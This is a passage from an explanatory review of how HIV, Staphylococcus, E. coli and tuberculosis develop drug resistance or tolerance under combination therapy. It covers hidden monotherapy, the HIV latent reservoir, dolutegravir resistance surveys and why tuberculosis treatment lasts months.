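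Larger datasets show the same patterns. Feder and colleagues examined virus from 6,717 people in a Stanford University database who had detectable virus while on their first three-drug treatment. Many samples contained only one or two resistance mutations. According to 2018 guidance from IAS-USA, a society of HIV specialists, when a first treatment fails, the virus typically resists one or two of the drugs, most often lamivudine, its close relative emtricitabine, or a non-nucleoside.

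Differences in mutation rate do not explain the order in which resistance appears. In every protease-inhibitor combination tested, lamivudine resistance came first more often than its share of the mutation rate would predict. The same was true of non-nucleoside resistance in all but one of the combinations containing a non-nucleoside. Lamivudine resistance is also unlikely to be common before treatment, because the usual mutation reduces the virus's growth by more than 40% when the drug is absent.

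The risk of resistance also lasts for years. British Columbia registers everyone treated for HIV and supplies the drugs free. Among 2,692 people there who began three-drug treatment between 1996 and 2005, the yearly chance of a first resistance mutation was highest in the first year and then declined slowly. It was still above zero after five years or more for every class of drug examined.

A virus resistant to only one of the drugs can reach detectable levels only if its R is above 1 somewhere in the body at some time. This couldn't happen if all three drugs were always present everywhere at full strength. The cause is probably hidden monotherapy, in which only one drug is acting in some place or at some time. This could arise because the drugs reach different parts of the body or because they wear off at different speeds.

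### Drugs that reach different tissues

Many HIV drugs reach only low concentrations in the brain, the genital tract and some lymph tissue. *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy and rapid evolution of multidrug resistance* (Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues, 2015) models the consequences for a treatment with two drugs, A and B. In the model, both drugs act in most of the body, only A acts in a small zone, and neither acts in a third, the sanctuary. Virus can migrate between the zones.

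The table shows R for each variant, calculated from the values used in the simulations. Without drugs, susceptible virus has an R of 4. Each drug blocks 99% of new infections by virus susceptible to it, and resistance to each drug reduces the virus's fitness by 5%.

| Variant | Sanctuary | Zone with only A | Main zone, with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Resistant to A | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.038 |
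| Resistant to B | 3.8 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Resistant to both | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

Suppose first that no zone has only drug A. Virus resistant to A arises in the sanctuary, but susceptible virus grows slightly faster there and keeps it rare. If the resistant virus migrates to the main zone, drug B stops it. Treatment fails only if a virus in the sanctuary gains both resistances at nearly the same time and then migrates.

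In parts of the body where only drug A is present, A-resistant virus can grow without competition and build up a lasting population. Any virus in that population can then gain resistance to drug B and spread through the rest of the body. This stepwise resistance can arise even in a patient who never misses a dose.

The zone can be very small and still matter. Let μ be the mutation rate, s the fitness cost and K the number of infected cells in the sanctuary. At equilibrium, about K·(μ/s) of these cells carry virus resistant to A, and about K·(μ/s)² carry virus resistant to both drugs. Migrating virus lands in each zone in proportion to the zone's size. The A-only zone therefore receives A-resistant virus at a rate proportional to (μ/s) times its own size, while the main zone receives doubly resistant virus at a rate proportional to (μ/s)² times its size. Over a long treatment, the stepwise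 route is the more likely one if

size of the A-only zone ÷ size of the main zone > μ/s.

With the simulation's mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ and fitness cost of 0.05, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. If the main zone contains 10 million cells the virus could infect, an A-only zone of 2,000 cells is enough. Doctors would be unlikely to find such a small zone by measuring drug levels in tissue samples.

If each drug acts alone in its own zone, the virus is more likely to become resistant first to the drug with the larger zone. The odds roughly equal the ratio of the two zones' sizes. They also rise with the mutation rate for that resistance and fall with its fitness cost, as in Nicholson and Antal's rule for comparing routes to double resistance.

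As in Nicholson and Antal's model, extending one drug's reach shrinks the sanctuary but enlarges the single-drug zone. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues varied the sizes of these two areas while keeping their total at 100,000 cells, and treatment failed fastest when the areas were about equal. Removing the whole sanctuary worked best, because new mutants came from there. That is not yet possible, because HIV also survives in a latent reservoir of long-lived cells that drugs do not affect. The researchers therefore recommend drugs that reach the same tissues, even if this leaves a larger sanctuary.

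Feder and colleagues tested whether uneven drug penetration could reproduce the clinical patterns by simulating 1,500 patients on the three drugs from the Kempf trial for up to ten years. Each patient had a main zone with full drug levels, a brain-like zone 3% as large with the lower levels measured in the fluid around the brain, and a sanctuary 1% as large with no drugs. All three patterns appeared for lamivudine: resistance kept arising for years, mutations arose one at a time, and lamivudine resistance came first.

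The yearly risk in this simulation declined, as it did in British Columbia, although the treatment did not improve. Patients with large virus populations developed resistance early, so those who remained had smaller populations and lower risk. When the patients' virus populations were more alike, the yearly risk stayed roughly constant. The risk in a group of patients can therefore fall even if each patient's risk stays constant.

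The simulated virus did not take the later steps of evolving resistance to nelfinavir or stavudine. Levels of both drugs in the brain-like zone were so low that resistance to them harmed the virus more than it helped. Those steps might occur in another tissue with a different mixture of drugs, but nobody knows the true sizes of these zones. Drug measurements are also hard to interpret, because the effect on the virus depends on the amount of active drug inside cells, while most studies report the concentration in whole tissue relative to blood.

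### Drugs that last for different lengths of time

Missed doses can produce the same sequence without any differences between tissues. Suppose a patient on the Kempf combination skips a day. Nelfinavir and stavudine lose most of their effect within 24 hours, but lamivudine lasts longer and is soon acting almost alone. Its level then falls into its mutant selection window. If the gap continues, the level drops too low to stop even susceptible virus, which then outgrows the resistant virus.

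One such gap is rarely enough for resistant virus to take over. Resistant virus declines whenever the patient is taking all three drugs, so to spread it must grow more during gaps than it declines between them. Some resistant virus must also exist when a gap begins, and after months of successful treatment there may be none. If a patient misses most doses, the drugs select only weakly for resistance, and treatment fails while the virus is still susceptible.

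Feder and colleagues tested this explanation by extending an earlier model of missed HIV doses. They again simulated 1,500 patients for ten years. Each patient had a fixed probability, from 0 to 100%, of missing any dose, and the same probability each year of an extra two-week break. The simulation tracked all eight combinations of resistance and susceptibility to the three drugs and updated drug levels every half hour.

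The simulations matched some of the evidence. Mutations often appeared one at a time, lamivudine resistance always came first, and some treatments failed without any resistance. But nearly all resistance in the simulations arose in the first year, while the virus population was still large. Of the simulated patients without resistance by the end of that year, 95.3% kept the virus suppressed for all ten years, so the model does not explain the late cases in British Columbia.

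Simulating patients' behaviour more realistically might change this result. On average, real patients take their drugs more regularly than the simulated ones did, but someone reliable for five years may then stop for several months. The simulated patients also missed each drug independently, whereas a patient taking a single combined pill misses all of them together. The earlier model predicted that some single-pill combinations would prevent resistance however irregularly patients took them.

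That model also offered an explanation for a finding about "boosted" protease inhibitors, which doctors give with a small dose of ritonavir to slow their breakdown in the liver. von Wyl (2007) found that these drugs were about as potent as non-nucleosides as first treatments, but that the virus was less often resistant when treatment with them failed. Boosted protease inhibitors have steep dose-response curves, so a modest fall in concentration takes them from stopping nearly all virus to stopping very little. They also leave the body fairly quickly. Their concentration therefore passes through the selection window quickly, and the virus that grows back is mostly susceptible.

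*Transmission Patterns of HIV-Subtypes A/AE versus B* criticizes this explanation for considering one drug at a time. Once the protease inhibitor has left the body, the remaining nucleosides should select for nucleoside resistance, yet treatment regularly fails with neither protease inhibitor nor nucleoside mutations. Failure without detectable resistance was also quite common on non-nucleosides, which leave the body slowly. Some of these cases could be due to patients stopping all their drugs, but the steepness of one drug's curve does not explain them.

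### The attempt to cover the tail

Non-nucleosides should be the clearest case of hidden monotherapy caused by drugs leaving the body at different speeds. When a patient stops all treatment, the other drugs disappear within a few days while the non-nucleoside remains, leaving a "tail" in which it acts alone. A single mutation can be enough to make the virus resistant to it. i-Base's *NNRTI resistance found in 12% of people stopping treatment with undetectable viral load* describes a study of people whose virus was under control when they stopped. Of those tested afterwards, 12% had resistance to non-nucleosides. The true share may have been higher, because those with resistance were tested a median of 12 months after stopping.

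Doctors tried to prevent this by keeping the non-nucleoside from acting alone after treatment stopped. They either stopped it first and continued the shorter-lived drugs for a while, or temporarily replaced it with another short-lived drug. An observational study within SMART, a large trial of treatment interruptions, compared these approaches with stopping all the drugs at once. Feder and colleagues report that these approaches made no difference to the risk of resistance.

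This counts against the tail as the main cause, though not decisively. Doctors chose how each patient stopped, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and some patients may have continued the covering drugs for too short a time. Pleuni Pennings, a member of Feder's team, has proposed instead that the virus population grows back during an interruption until it is large enough for ordinary mutation to produce resistant variants again, and that resuming treatment then selects them. If this is right, covering the tail cannot help much, because the danger comes from the regrowth and the restart.

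Deliberate monotherapy can also have effects that outlast the drug. In poorer countries, clinics used to give women a single dose of nevirapine around childbirth to protect the baby from infection. Shiri and Welte (2008), in *Transient antiretroviral therapy selecting for common HIV-1 mutations*, modelled the temporary increase in nevirapine-resistant virus that follows. In their model, this increase caused variants resistant to several drugs to appear much sooner.

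### Improving the other drugs

Under hidden monotherapy, the virus is more likely to become resistant first to the drug that reaches furthest or lasts longest than to the one that is least potent, shortest-lived or penetrates least. This is because the drug with the greatest reach or duration is left acting alone. Making lamivudine last even longer would therefore not protect it. It needs partners that reach the same places and remain active for as long.

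Moreno-Gamez and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why *Staphylococcus aureus* often becomes resistant to rifampicin when it is paired with vancomycin. Doctors sometimes combine the two to treat more of the body, because vancomycin penetrates tissues poorly and rifampicin penetrates them well.

The other half of the Kempf trial provides the best clinical evidence. Its 326 patients took the same lamivudine and stavudine, but with boosted lopinavir instead of nelfinavir. Boosted lopinavir lasts longer and reaches effective levels in the fluid around the brain. Within two years, 19 of these patients (6%) developed resistance, compared with 79 of 327 (24%) on nelfinavir. Replacing one drug reduced resistance by about three quarters, including resistance to lamivudine, which both groups took.

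The trial cannot show which property of lopinavir was responsible. If uneven penetration was the problem, lopinavir may have reduced the amount of tissue in which lamivudine acted alone to about a quarter. If missed doses were the problem, it may have shortened the periods of lamivudine monotherapy. Lopinavir could also simply be a stronger drug, keeping lamivudine-resistant virus further below R = 1 everywhere. Feder and colleagues conclude that gaps in drug coverage across tissues, over time or both may be responsible for resistance on three drugs, and that no existing model reproduces all the evidence.

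### Dolutegravir and two-drug treatment

The standard treatment in most of the world is now a daily pill containing tenofovir, lamivudine and dolutegravir, an integrase inhibitor. Dolutegravir has a high genetic barrier to resistance. The virus usually needs several mutations to resist it strongly, and the single mutations that give partial resistance tend to slow the virus's growth.

This barrier matters more than the number of drugs in the pill, because a combination's strength is limited by how many mutations the virus needs in the place or period where the patient is least protected. In a patient with 150,000 infected cells in whom only the longest-lasting drug is acting, about 15 resistant viruses arise every day if one mutation defeats that drug, however many other drugs were prescribed. If the virus needs two mutations and neither alone raises R above 1, a virus with both arises about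 once in two years.

Two drugs can be enough if one of them is dolutegravir. In the GEMINI trials, which enrolled more than 1,400 previously untreated people, 91% of those on dolutegravir and lamivudine had suppressed virus after 48 weeks, compared with 93% of those on dolutegravir and two other drugs. None of the patients whose treatment failed had developed resistance. However, the trials excluded people whose virus already had major resistance mutations, so the result applies only when both drugs work at the start. Dolutegravir alone is not enough. Researchers in the Netherlands stopped a trial of it as a single drug after virus rebounded in several patients, some of whom had developed resistance to it.

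Large treatment programmes create a similar situation when they move patients to the new pill without testing for resistance. Someone whose earlier treatment was failing may carry virus that resists lamivudine, and sometimes tenofovir too. Bhatt (2025) reports on adults in Gaza province, Mozambique, who had switched from a non-nucleoside combination. Laboratories sequenced virus from 183 people whose viral load was still high after three counselling sessions about taking their pills, and 36 (19.6%) had virus that resisted dolutegravir. The virus resisted only dolutegravir in 4 of these people, dolutegravir and lamivudine in 20, and all three drugs in 12. People with uncontrolled virus before the switch had about twice the odds of treatment failure afterwards.

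A study in Lesotho found the same association in a broader group of patients. *Dolutegravir resistance has not risen in Lesotho cohort*, an aidsmap conference report from November 2026, gives resistance results for 298 people with repeatedly detectable virus on dolutegravir, of whom 24 (8.1%) had resistance to it. Each patient was also taking lamivudine and either tenofovir, abacavir or zidovudine. Among patients with results for this third drug, the virus was resistant to it in 12 of 20 people with dolutegravir resistance, compared with 10 of 226 without.

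Neither study establishes which resistance came first in most patients. One Lesotho patient had lamivudine-resistant virus before switching to dolutegravir. The patient's viral load fell but was never fully suppressed, and dolutegravir resistance appeared about a year and a half later. This sequence would be expected if resistance to dolutegravir evolves more easily when its partner drugs are weakened, but a single case cannot prove it. People who often miss doses could also accumulate resistance to every drug in the pill without one resistance causing another.

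### How common dolutegravir resistance has become

By the end of 2024, 31.6 million people were taking HIV drugs, according to WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2025). In low- and middle-income countries, more than 95% of adults who stay in care on dolutegravir-based treatment have suppressed virus within 6 to 24 months. Among people with detectable virus, recent studies in four countries found dolutegravir resistance in 3.9% to 19.6%. The 19.6% figure comes from people with long previous treatment and matches the figure from Mozambique. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024) gives 3.9% to 8.6% for the other surveys.

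These percentages describe only people whose treatment is not working, a small minority of patients. Even if a tenth of all patients had detectable virus and a fifth of those had resistance, only 2% of patients would have dolutegravir-resistant virus. In a programme with millions of patients, many people would still need drugs that are more expensive or harder to obtain.

Forecasts and recent observations differ on how fast resistance is growing. WHO cites a model for South Africa in which resistance among people whose dolutegravir treatment is failing rises from 18% in 2023 to 42% by 2035 if nothing changes. In Lesotho, aidsmap reports no increase over three years. The Lesotho researchers had results for only 298 of 745 eligible people, mainly because the others had not consented to the use of stored samples or had no sample available, so they could have missed a moderate rise. Many patients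 with virus already resistant to the partner drugs switched to dolutegravir in the first years of the rollout. If they account for most of the resistance, its growth could slow as more people start treatment on dolutegravir with fully susceptible virus.

The usual WHO criterion for treatment failure is two consecutive results of at least 1,000 copies of virus per millilitre. In Lesotho, 15 of the 24 people with dolutegravir resistance did not meet it when researchers tested their virus. Programmes that wait for patients to meet this criterion before testing for resistance give a partly resistant virus more time to gain further mutations.

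### Long-acting injections

Injections that last for months remove the problem of missed daily pills. They could create another problem, because a patient who misses an injection may have falling drug levels for months instead of days. If two injected drugs decline at different rates, the longer-lasting one eventually acts alone.

The long-acting combination of cabotegravir, an integrase inhibitor, and rilpivirine, a non-nucleoside, is also vulnerable to pre-existing resistance. WHO reports rilpivirine resistance in 16.6% of previously untreated people starting treatment in Eswatini, compared with none in a survey in Tajikistan. In a patient with rilpivirine-resistant virus, cabotegravir would act alone from the first injection. WHO therefore advises that some countries would need to test patients for resistance before using this combination.

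HIV-negative people also take some of these drugs to prevent infection. Prevention can use fewer drugs than treatment because there is normally no virus population to evolve. But if someone has an unnoticed infection, the preventive drugs become an inadequate treatment. WHO reviewed 310 infections among people taking preventive pills containing tenofovir and found resistance to tenofovir or lamivudine in 20%. Resistance was more than ten times as common in people who started the pills with an undiagnosed infection.

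Cabotegravir injections every two months are highly effective at preventing infection, but the rare person who becomes infected while using them may develop virus that also resists dolutegravir, the main drug used for treatment. Lenacapavir, given every six months, acts on the virus's protein shell, and WHO does not expect resistance to it to affect the recommended treatments. Most known lenacapavir resistance mutations also reduce the virus's ability to copy itself, which should limit their spread to other people.

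## Dormant cells: the HIV reservoir and bacterial persisters

A drug combination can reach every tissue at full strength and still leave survivors that are not resistant to any of its drugs. Most drugs against infections interfere with something a pathogen does as it grows or copies itself, such as building a cell wall or inserting viral DNA into a chromosome. A dormant pathogen does none of this, so it can outlast the treatment and then start growing again, and its descendants are as susceptible as its ancestors were. Weed seeds in the soil and some tumour cells survive treatment in a similar way.

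### Resistance, tolerance and persistence

Researchers used to measure these kinds of survival in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) set out common definitions.

Resistance is usually measured by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration of a drug that prevents growth. Tolerance lets a population survive a drug for longer but not grow in it, so the MIC stays the same. Tolerance is measured by the time the drug takes to kill 99% of the population. Persistence is tolerance in only part of a population. The tolerant cells, called persisters, need not differ genetically from the others, and they regrow into a population as susceptible as the original.

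The table shows how a billion bacteria would fare at a drug concentration far above the MIC of susceptible cells if the drug killed 99% of susceptible cells every hour, 99% of tolerant cells every 4 hours and 99% of persisters every 20 hours.

| Population | Alive after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 10 million | 1,000 | None |
| Tolerant | 316 million | 32 million | 10,000 |
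| Susceptible, with 1 persister in 10,000 | 10.1 million | 51,000 | 10,000 |
| Fully resistant | Growing | Growing | Growing |

A kill curve plots the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale against time. The first two populations follow straight lines, and the tolerant one falls less steeply. The third falls steeply, then bends and falls slowly once only persisters remain. Researchers recognise persistence by this bend. They could not distinguish the second population from the third with a single count at 10 hours.

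If a fraction α of the cells are persisters, the share of the population alive after time t is

S(t) = (1 − α)e^(ψt) + αe^(ψ*t),

where ψ and ψ* are the growth rates of ordinary cells and persisters under the drug. In the example, α is 0.0001, ψ is −4.6 per hour and ψ* is −0.23 per hour. Reducing a billion susceptible cells to one takes 4.5 hours, but with persisters it takes 50.

A higher dose does little to shorten the time needed to kill dormant bacteria. In the model that Balaban and colleagues use, the death rate rises with concentration only up to a limit, and tolerance lowers that limit. Many antibiotics kill by causing a cell's active machinery to damage the cell, so a cell whose machinery is barely running suffers little damage at any dose.

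Adding a second drug may not help much either, because persisters often survive antibiotics from several classes. If 1 cell in 10,000 is dormant, and dormancy protects it from both drugs, about 1 cell in 10,000 survives the pair, whereas multiplying the two survival rates would give 1 in 100 million. Dormancy has the same effect on this calculation as cross-resistance, although no cell has become resistant.

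### HIV's latent reservoir

HIV normally multiplies in active CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, and usually kills them within days. Some infected cells instead return to a resting state and can survive for years. Resting cells lack active forms of the proteins that switch on the virus's genes, so the viral DNA in their chromosomes, called a provirus, stays silent. The cell then makes no viral proteins that the immune system could recognise. *The forces driving clonal expansion of the HIV-1 latent reservoir* explains that HIV drugs protect uninfected cells but neither kill infected cells nor stop a provirus from becoming active.

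The reservoir forms within the first week of infection. *HIV-1 Latency* puts it at about one in a million resting CD4 cells, or fewer than 10 million cells in the whole body. Early studies of treated patients found that the reservoir halved every 44 months. At that rate, a reservoir of a million cells would take about 73 years, or 20 halvings, to shrink to one cell.

Even a 44-month half-life for the reservoir was too optimistic. McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023), in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, studied 42 people whose treatment had suppressed the virus for an average of 22 years. They activated resting cells in the laboratory and counted how many released virus that could infect other cells. They found 0.62 such cells per million, compared with 0.54 in people treated for less than seven years. Steady decay with a 44-month half-life would have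 left only 0.02 per million.

In the best-fitting models, the reservoir grew slowly after the first several years, although the data were also compatible with no change. A second test, which counts proviruses that look genetically intact, showed a decline with a half-life of nine years. Some of those proviruses may be defective or very hard to activate, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

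The reservoir lasts because infected cells divide, and their copies replace any dormant cells that die. T cells multiply when they meet the microbe they recognise, and infected ones copy the provirus along with their own DNA. In the long-treated group, about 80% of the infectious viruses had an outer-protein gene identical to that of another virus from the same blood sample.

When patients stop treatment, the virus usually returns to detectable levels within two to four weeks. If each infected cell gives rise to 10 others, as in the simulations of Feder and colleagues, a single reactivated cell could lead to 100,000 infected cells after five rounds of infection. Removing most of the reservoir would therefore gain little time. If a full reservoir restarted the infection once a week on average, removing 90% of it would lengthen the average wait to only ten weeks.

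The reservoir also preserves resistant virus from earlier in the infection. A resistant virus that infects a cell shortly before it becomes dormant leaves a provirus with the same mutations. If the patient later stops the drug, susceptible virus may outgrow the resistant virus until ordinary blood tests no longer detect the resistance, but the stored copy remains. Restarting the drug years later can select for that variant as soon as its cell becomes active. Doctors therefore consider a patient's whole treatment history when they choose new drugs, because the stored virus may already resist a drug that appears effective on a current test.

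### The dispute over continuing replication

Most people on successful treatment still have traces of virus in their blood. Some researchers have argued that HIV continues to infect new cells in tissues that drugs penetrate poorly, particularly lymph nodes. Others attribute the traces to cells infected before treatment. *HIV evolution and diversity in ART-treated patients* points out that current drugs do not stop these cells from releasing virus, so finding virus in the blood does not prove that new cells have been infected.

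Genetic evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. Each new infection involves error-prone copying and inserts viral DNA at a new place in the chromosomes, so continuing replication should produce accumulating mutations and scattered insertion sites. When an infected cell divides, however, both daughter cells inherit the same viral sequence at the same site, according to *Persistent HIV-1 Viremia on Antiretroviral Therapy*.

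*Modeling HIV persistence and cure studies* reviews the main evidence for continuing replication, which came from Lorenzo-Redondo and colleagues. They sampled blood and lymph tissue when treatment began and again three and six months later, and found signs that the virus was still evolving. Earlier studies had found no such signs, but hadn't combined lymph tissue with such closely spaced early samples. Several other groups replied that the result was probably an artefact. Many short-lived infected cells die during those first months, so the mixture of viral sequences changes even if the virus makes no new copies.

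Other studies suggest that HIV does not keep replicating during treatment. *Proviruses with identical sequences comprise a large fraction of the replication-competent HIV* cites sensitive tests that found no viral evolution during long-term treatment, and trials in which adding further drugs did not reduce the remaining virus. The trials are weaker evidence, because the added drugs would also make no difference if they failed to reach the tissue where the virus might be replicating. *No evidence for ongoing replication on ART in SIV-infected macaques* describes a 2024 experiment with SIV, a relative of HIV, that also found no sign of replication during treatment.

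These results favour long-lived, dividing cells as the main source of the virus, although they do not rule out a small pocket of replication in some patients. The drug-penetration models of Moreno-Gamez and colleagues assume a sanctuary where virus keeps growing, which is probably small or absent in most people whose virus is well suppressed. This affects how widely the models apply. The reservoir could partly take the place of a sanctuary by releasing virus into a zone where only one drug is acting.

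The dispute also matters for curing HIV. If the virus keeps replicating in lymph nodes, researchers should look for drugs that penetrate them better. Otherwise, such drugs would leave the reservoir intact, and a cure would have to remove or permanently silence the infected cells.

### Tolerance before resistance

Bacterial tolerance, unlike a latent HIV infection, can evolve quickly during treatment. In *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) exposed 14 cultures of *E. coli* to a high dose of ampicillin for 4.5 hours a day and let them regrow in fresh medium between exposures. Eleven became resistant, with an MIC at least seven times that of their ancestors.

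In the three cultures that the researchers followed closely, tolerance evolved before resistance. After three or four daily cycles, most bacteria waited longer before resuming growth. Ampicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so those that waited more than 4.5 hours survived the exposure. The MIC rose only after 7 to 17 cycles. Sequencing showed that the first successful resistant bacteria carried both a tolerance mutation and a resistance mutation. When the researchers reversed the tolerance mutation, the delay in growth disappeared but the MIC stayed high.

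Tolerance evolved first because mutations in many different genes can cause it, while strong ampicillin resistance requires a change in one short stretch of DNA. Tolerance also made resistance more likely to spread. The resistance mutations raised the MIC about tenfold, still below the ampicillin concentration in the experiment, so a bacterium with this partial resistance but no tolerance would usually die at the next exposure.

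The calculation runs as follows. A mutant that arises n generations before the next exposure has 2ⁿ descendants by the time the drug arrives. If each survives with probability s, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − s)^(2ⁿ).

After five generations, a cell has 32 descendants. If 1 in 1,000 cells survives the exposure, the lineage has about a 3% chance of surviving it. If tolerance raises cell survival to 1 in 100, the lineage's chance is about 28%. Using their measured values, Levin-Reisman and colleagues estimated that without tolerance the resistance mutations would have taken more than 100 cycles to become established.

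The effect was greatest at doses above the mutant selection window, which are too high for any single mutation to give full resistance. Tolerant bacteria can survive even these doses long enough to acquire two resistance mutations one at a time.

### How tolerance to one drug exposes its partner

In *Effect of tolerance on the evolution of antibiotic resistance under drug combinations* (2020), Liu, Gefen and colleagues looked for the same sequence in bacteria from two hospital patients with bloodstream infections of MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related antibiotics. Both infections had lasted two weeks despite treatment with several drugs.

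CIDRAP's *Antibiotic tolerance can affect combo treatments, study finds* (2020) describes a patient who began on vancomycin alone and had vancomycin-tolerant bacteria within four days. Doctors then added rifampicin, and on day 8 they replaced vancomycin with daptomycin. The tolerant bacteria were also tolerant to daptomycin before the patient had taken it. When exposed to rifampicin in the laboratory, they quickly became resistant to it, while bacteria from the first day of treatment did not.

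A numerical example shows how this can happen even if no bacterium resists daptomycin.

Suppose the infection contains 10 bacteria resistant to rifampicin. Daptomycin levels fall between doses, and any bacterium that can grow doubles four times before the next dose, leaving 16 descendants. If each dose kills 99.99% of ordinary bacteria, a rifampicin-resistant one leaves on average 0.0001 × 16 = 0.0016 descendants per dose. The partner drug, daptomycin, therefore eliminates the resistant lineage.

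If the whole population has become tolerant, each dose kills only 90%. A rifampicin-resistant bacterium then leaves 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 descendants per dose, so the original 10 grow to about 1,100 after ten doses. Tolerant bacteria without rifampicin resistance survive each dose equally well, but rifampicin prevents them from regrowing, so their numbers fall by at least 90% each time. Only the rifampicin-resistant bacteria have an R above 1, so they take over.

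The redundancy condition is no longer met because daptomycin no longer keeps R below 1 for these bacteria over a full dosing cycle. A standard laboratory test would not detect this because it measures the MIC, which tolerance does not change.

The team found the same effect in *E. coli* with some combinations of drugs from four other classes. The clinical evidence is more limited. It comes from two patients, and the one with the detailed history received only one drug for the first four days. Adding rifampicin then resembled the old mistake of adding one drug to a failing tuberculosis regimen. *Rapid resistance development to three antistaphylococcal therapies in antibiotic-tolerant staphylococcus aureus bacteremia*, a 2021 clinical report, describes a similar sequence.

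Starting both drugs together does not always prevent tolerance. *Evolution of Antibiotic Tolerance Shapes Resistance Development in Chronic Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infections* describes repeatedly treating another hospital bacterium with tobramycin and ciprofloxacin. Within 7 to 9 cycles, the combination had become 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at killing the bacteria. Every lineage was highly tolerant to both drugs, but none had developed significant resistance to either.

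Despite these findings, two drugs can still be better than one. In *Combination therapy delays antimicrobial resistance after adaptive laboratory evolution of Staphylococcus aureus*, a 2025 study, adding rifampicin to other antibiotics generally delayed resistance but did not prevent it. In Scientific American's *Bacteria “Tolerant” of One Antibiotic Are More Likely to Develop Resistance*, two pharmacists who wrote a commentary on the MRSA findings said they still saw a clear role for combinations, because these suppress resistance in bacteria that are not tolerant. Doctors cannot yet tell which patients have tolerant bacteria, because hospital laboratories have no routine test for tolerance.

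### Why tuberculosis treatment takes months

Tuberculosis treatment has to last far longer than the multiplication argument alone requires. *Short-Course Chemotherapy for Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Fox and Mitchison, 1975) describes a trial in East Africa and Zambia that showed why. The trial divided more than 1,100 patients with severe disease into five groups. Four received streptomycin and isoniazid for six months, three of them with an additional drug, and the fifth received standard treatment for 18 months.

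All four six-month regimens prevented resistance almost completely. Of 690 patients assessed at the end of treatment, only one still had tuberculosis with drug-resistant bacilli. But relapse rates over the next two years differed greatly.

| Drug added to streptomycin and isoniazid | Patients who relapsed |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Thiacetazone | 22% |
| Pyrazinamide | 8% |
| Rifampicin | 3% |

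In nearly all the patients who relapsed, the bacilli were still fully susceptible to streptomycin and isoniazid. Each drug had prevented resistance to the other, but the combination had left some bacilli alive. Fox and Mitchison distinguished two purposes for combining drugs, which are to deal with genetic differences between bacilli (resistant mutants) and to deal with differences in how active the bacilli are.

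Denis Mitchison developed the second idea into an account of four subpopulations. Most bacilli grow steadily, and isoniazid kills these best. A second group grows very slowly in acidic surroundings, where pyrazinamide works. A third is dormant most of the time but has short bursts of activity, during which rifampicin can kill it. The fourth is completely dormant. According to *Tedizolid, Faropenem, and Moxifloxacin Combination With Potential Activity Against Nonreplicating Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, no drug was effective against this group when Mitchison set out the full hypothesis in 1979.

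Laboratory experiments suggested why the drugs might differ. Rifampicin began to reduce the bacilli's RNA production within 20 minutes, while isoniazid needed at least 24 hours of exposure to kill them. A bacillus that became active for only a few hours could therefore escape isoniazid but not rifampicin. Pyrazinamide worked better when acidity slowed the bacilli's growth. Six hours of exposure stopped growth for 40 days in the most acidic medium tested, where the bacilli could barely multiply, but had no such effect in the two less acidic media.

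Later work supports the general idea better than the details. Greenstein and Aldridge (2023), in *Tools to develop antibiotic combinations that target drug tolerance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, report that bacilli in caseum, the dead tissue inside tuberculosis lesions, grow slowly or not at all and are very hard to kill. But caseum has a near-neutral pH in some lesions, so acidity cannot be the main cause of dormancy everywhere. Low oxygen, a diet of fats and a shortage of iron can also slow the bacilli's growth.

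The drugs may also change the survivors. In *Emergence of antibiotic-specific Mycobacterium tuberculosis phenotypes during prolonged treatment of mice* (2024), researchers gave mice one of six drugs for 28 days and found a different pattern of gene activity in the surviving bacilli for each drug. The survivors were least active after rifampicin, pyrazinamide or bedaquiline, the three drugs that do most to shorten treatment. Those drugs may have killed the more active bacilli or made bacilli less active, so the result does not confirm that four fixed groups exist before treatment.

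### Longer treatment and drugs for resting bacteria

The simplest remedy is to treat for long enough to outlast the dormant cells, and this works in tuberculosis. With rifampicin and pyrazinamide, doctors cut the standard course from 24 months in the 1970s to six, with relapse in 1–2% of patients. *Using biomarkers to predict TB treatment duration (Predict TB)* reports relapse rates of roughly 12% with four-month courses and up to 20% with three-month courses. About 80% of patients therefore take at least three months of unnecessary treatment, because doctors cannot reliably identify in advance who would relapse after a shorter course.

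The right drugs can shorten the course further. In three trials that replaced one of the standard drugs with a fluoroquinolone and ended treatment after four months, 15–20% of patients relapsed. A later four-month regimen worked about as well as the six-month standard. It combined the fluoroquinolone moxifloxacin with isoniazid, pyrazinamide and rifapentine, a longer-lasting relative of rifampicin.

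Fox and Mitchison also predicted that a larger dose of rifampicin would kill more of the semi-dormant bacilli, because concentrations would stay high for more of each day. The recent trial in which high-dose rifampicin cut treatment to four months is consistent with this prediction, but the other recent trial is not. A higher dose could help by lengthening the effective exposure, even if it did not make the drug kill faster.

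For other bacteria, researchers are looking for antibiotics that do not depend on an active metabolism. *Modulating the evolutionary trajectory of tolerance using antibiotics with different metabolic dependencies* compared five drugs, each given to *E. coli* for six hours a day. Tolerance evolved under ampicillin and ciprofloxacin, which kill active cells much better than resting ones, but not under gentamicin, halicin or mitomycin C, which depend less on metabolism.

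This may not hold for every species. The *Pseudomonas* lineages became tolerant to tobramycin, which is in the same class as gentamicin. Many did so by delaying growth for an average of three hours, the length of each exposure. If bacteria can match a fixed schedule this closely, exposures that are longer or vary in length should be harder to survive by delaying growth.

### Waking or silencing latent HIV

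Longer treatment cannot eliminate HIV's reservoir, because dividing cells replace those that die. One alternative, known as "shock and kill", activates latent proviruses while the patient keeps taking HIV drugs. The drugs prevent the released virus from infecting new cells, and the virus or the immune system should then kill the cells that produced it.

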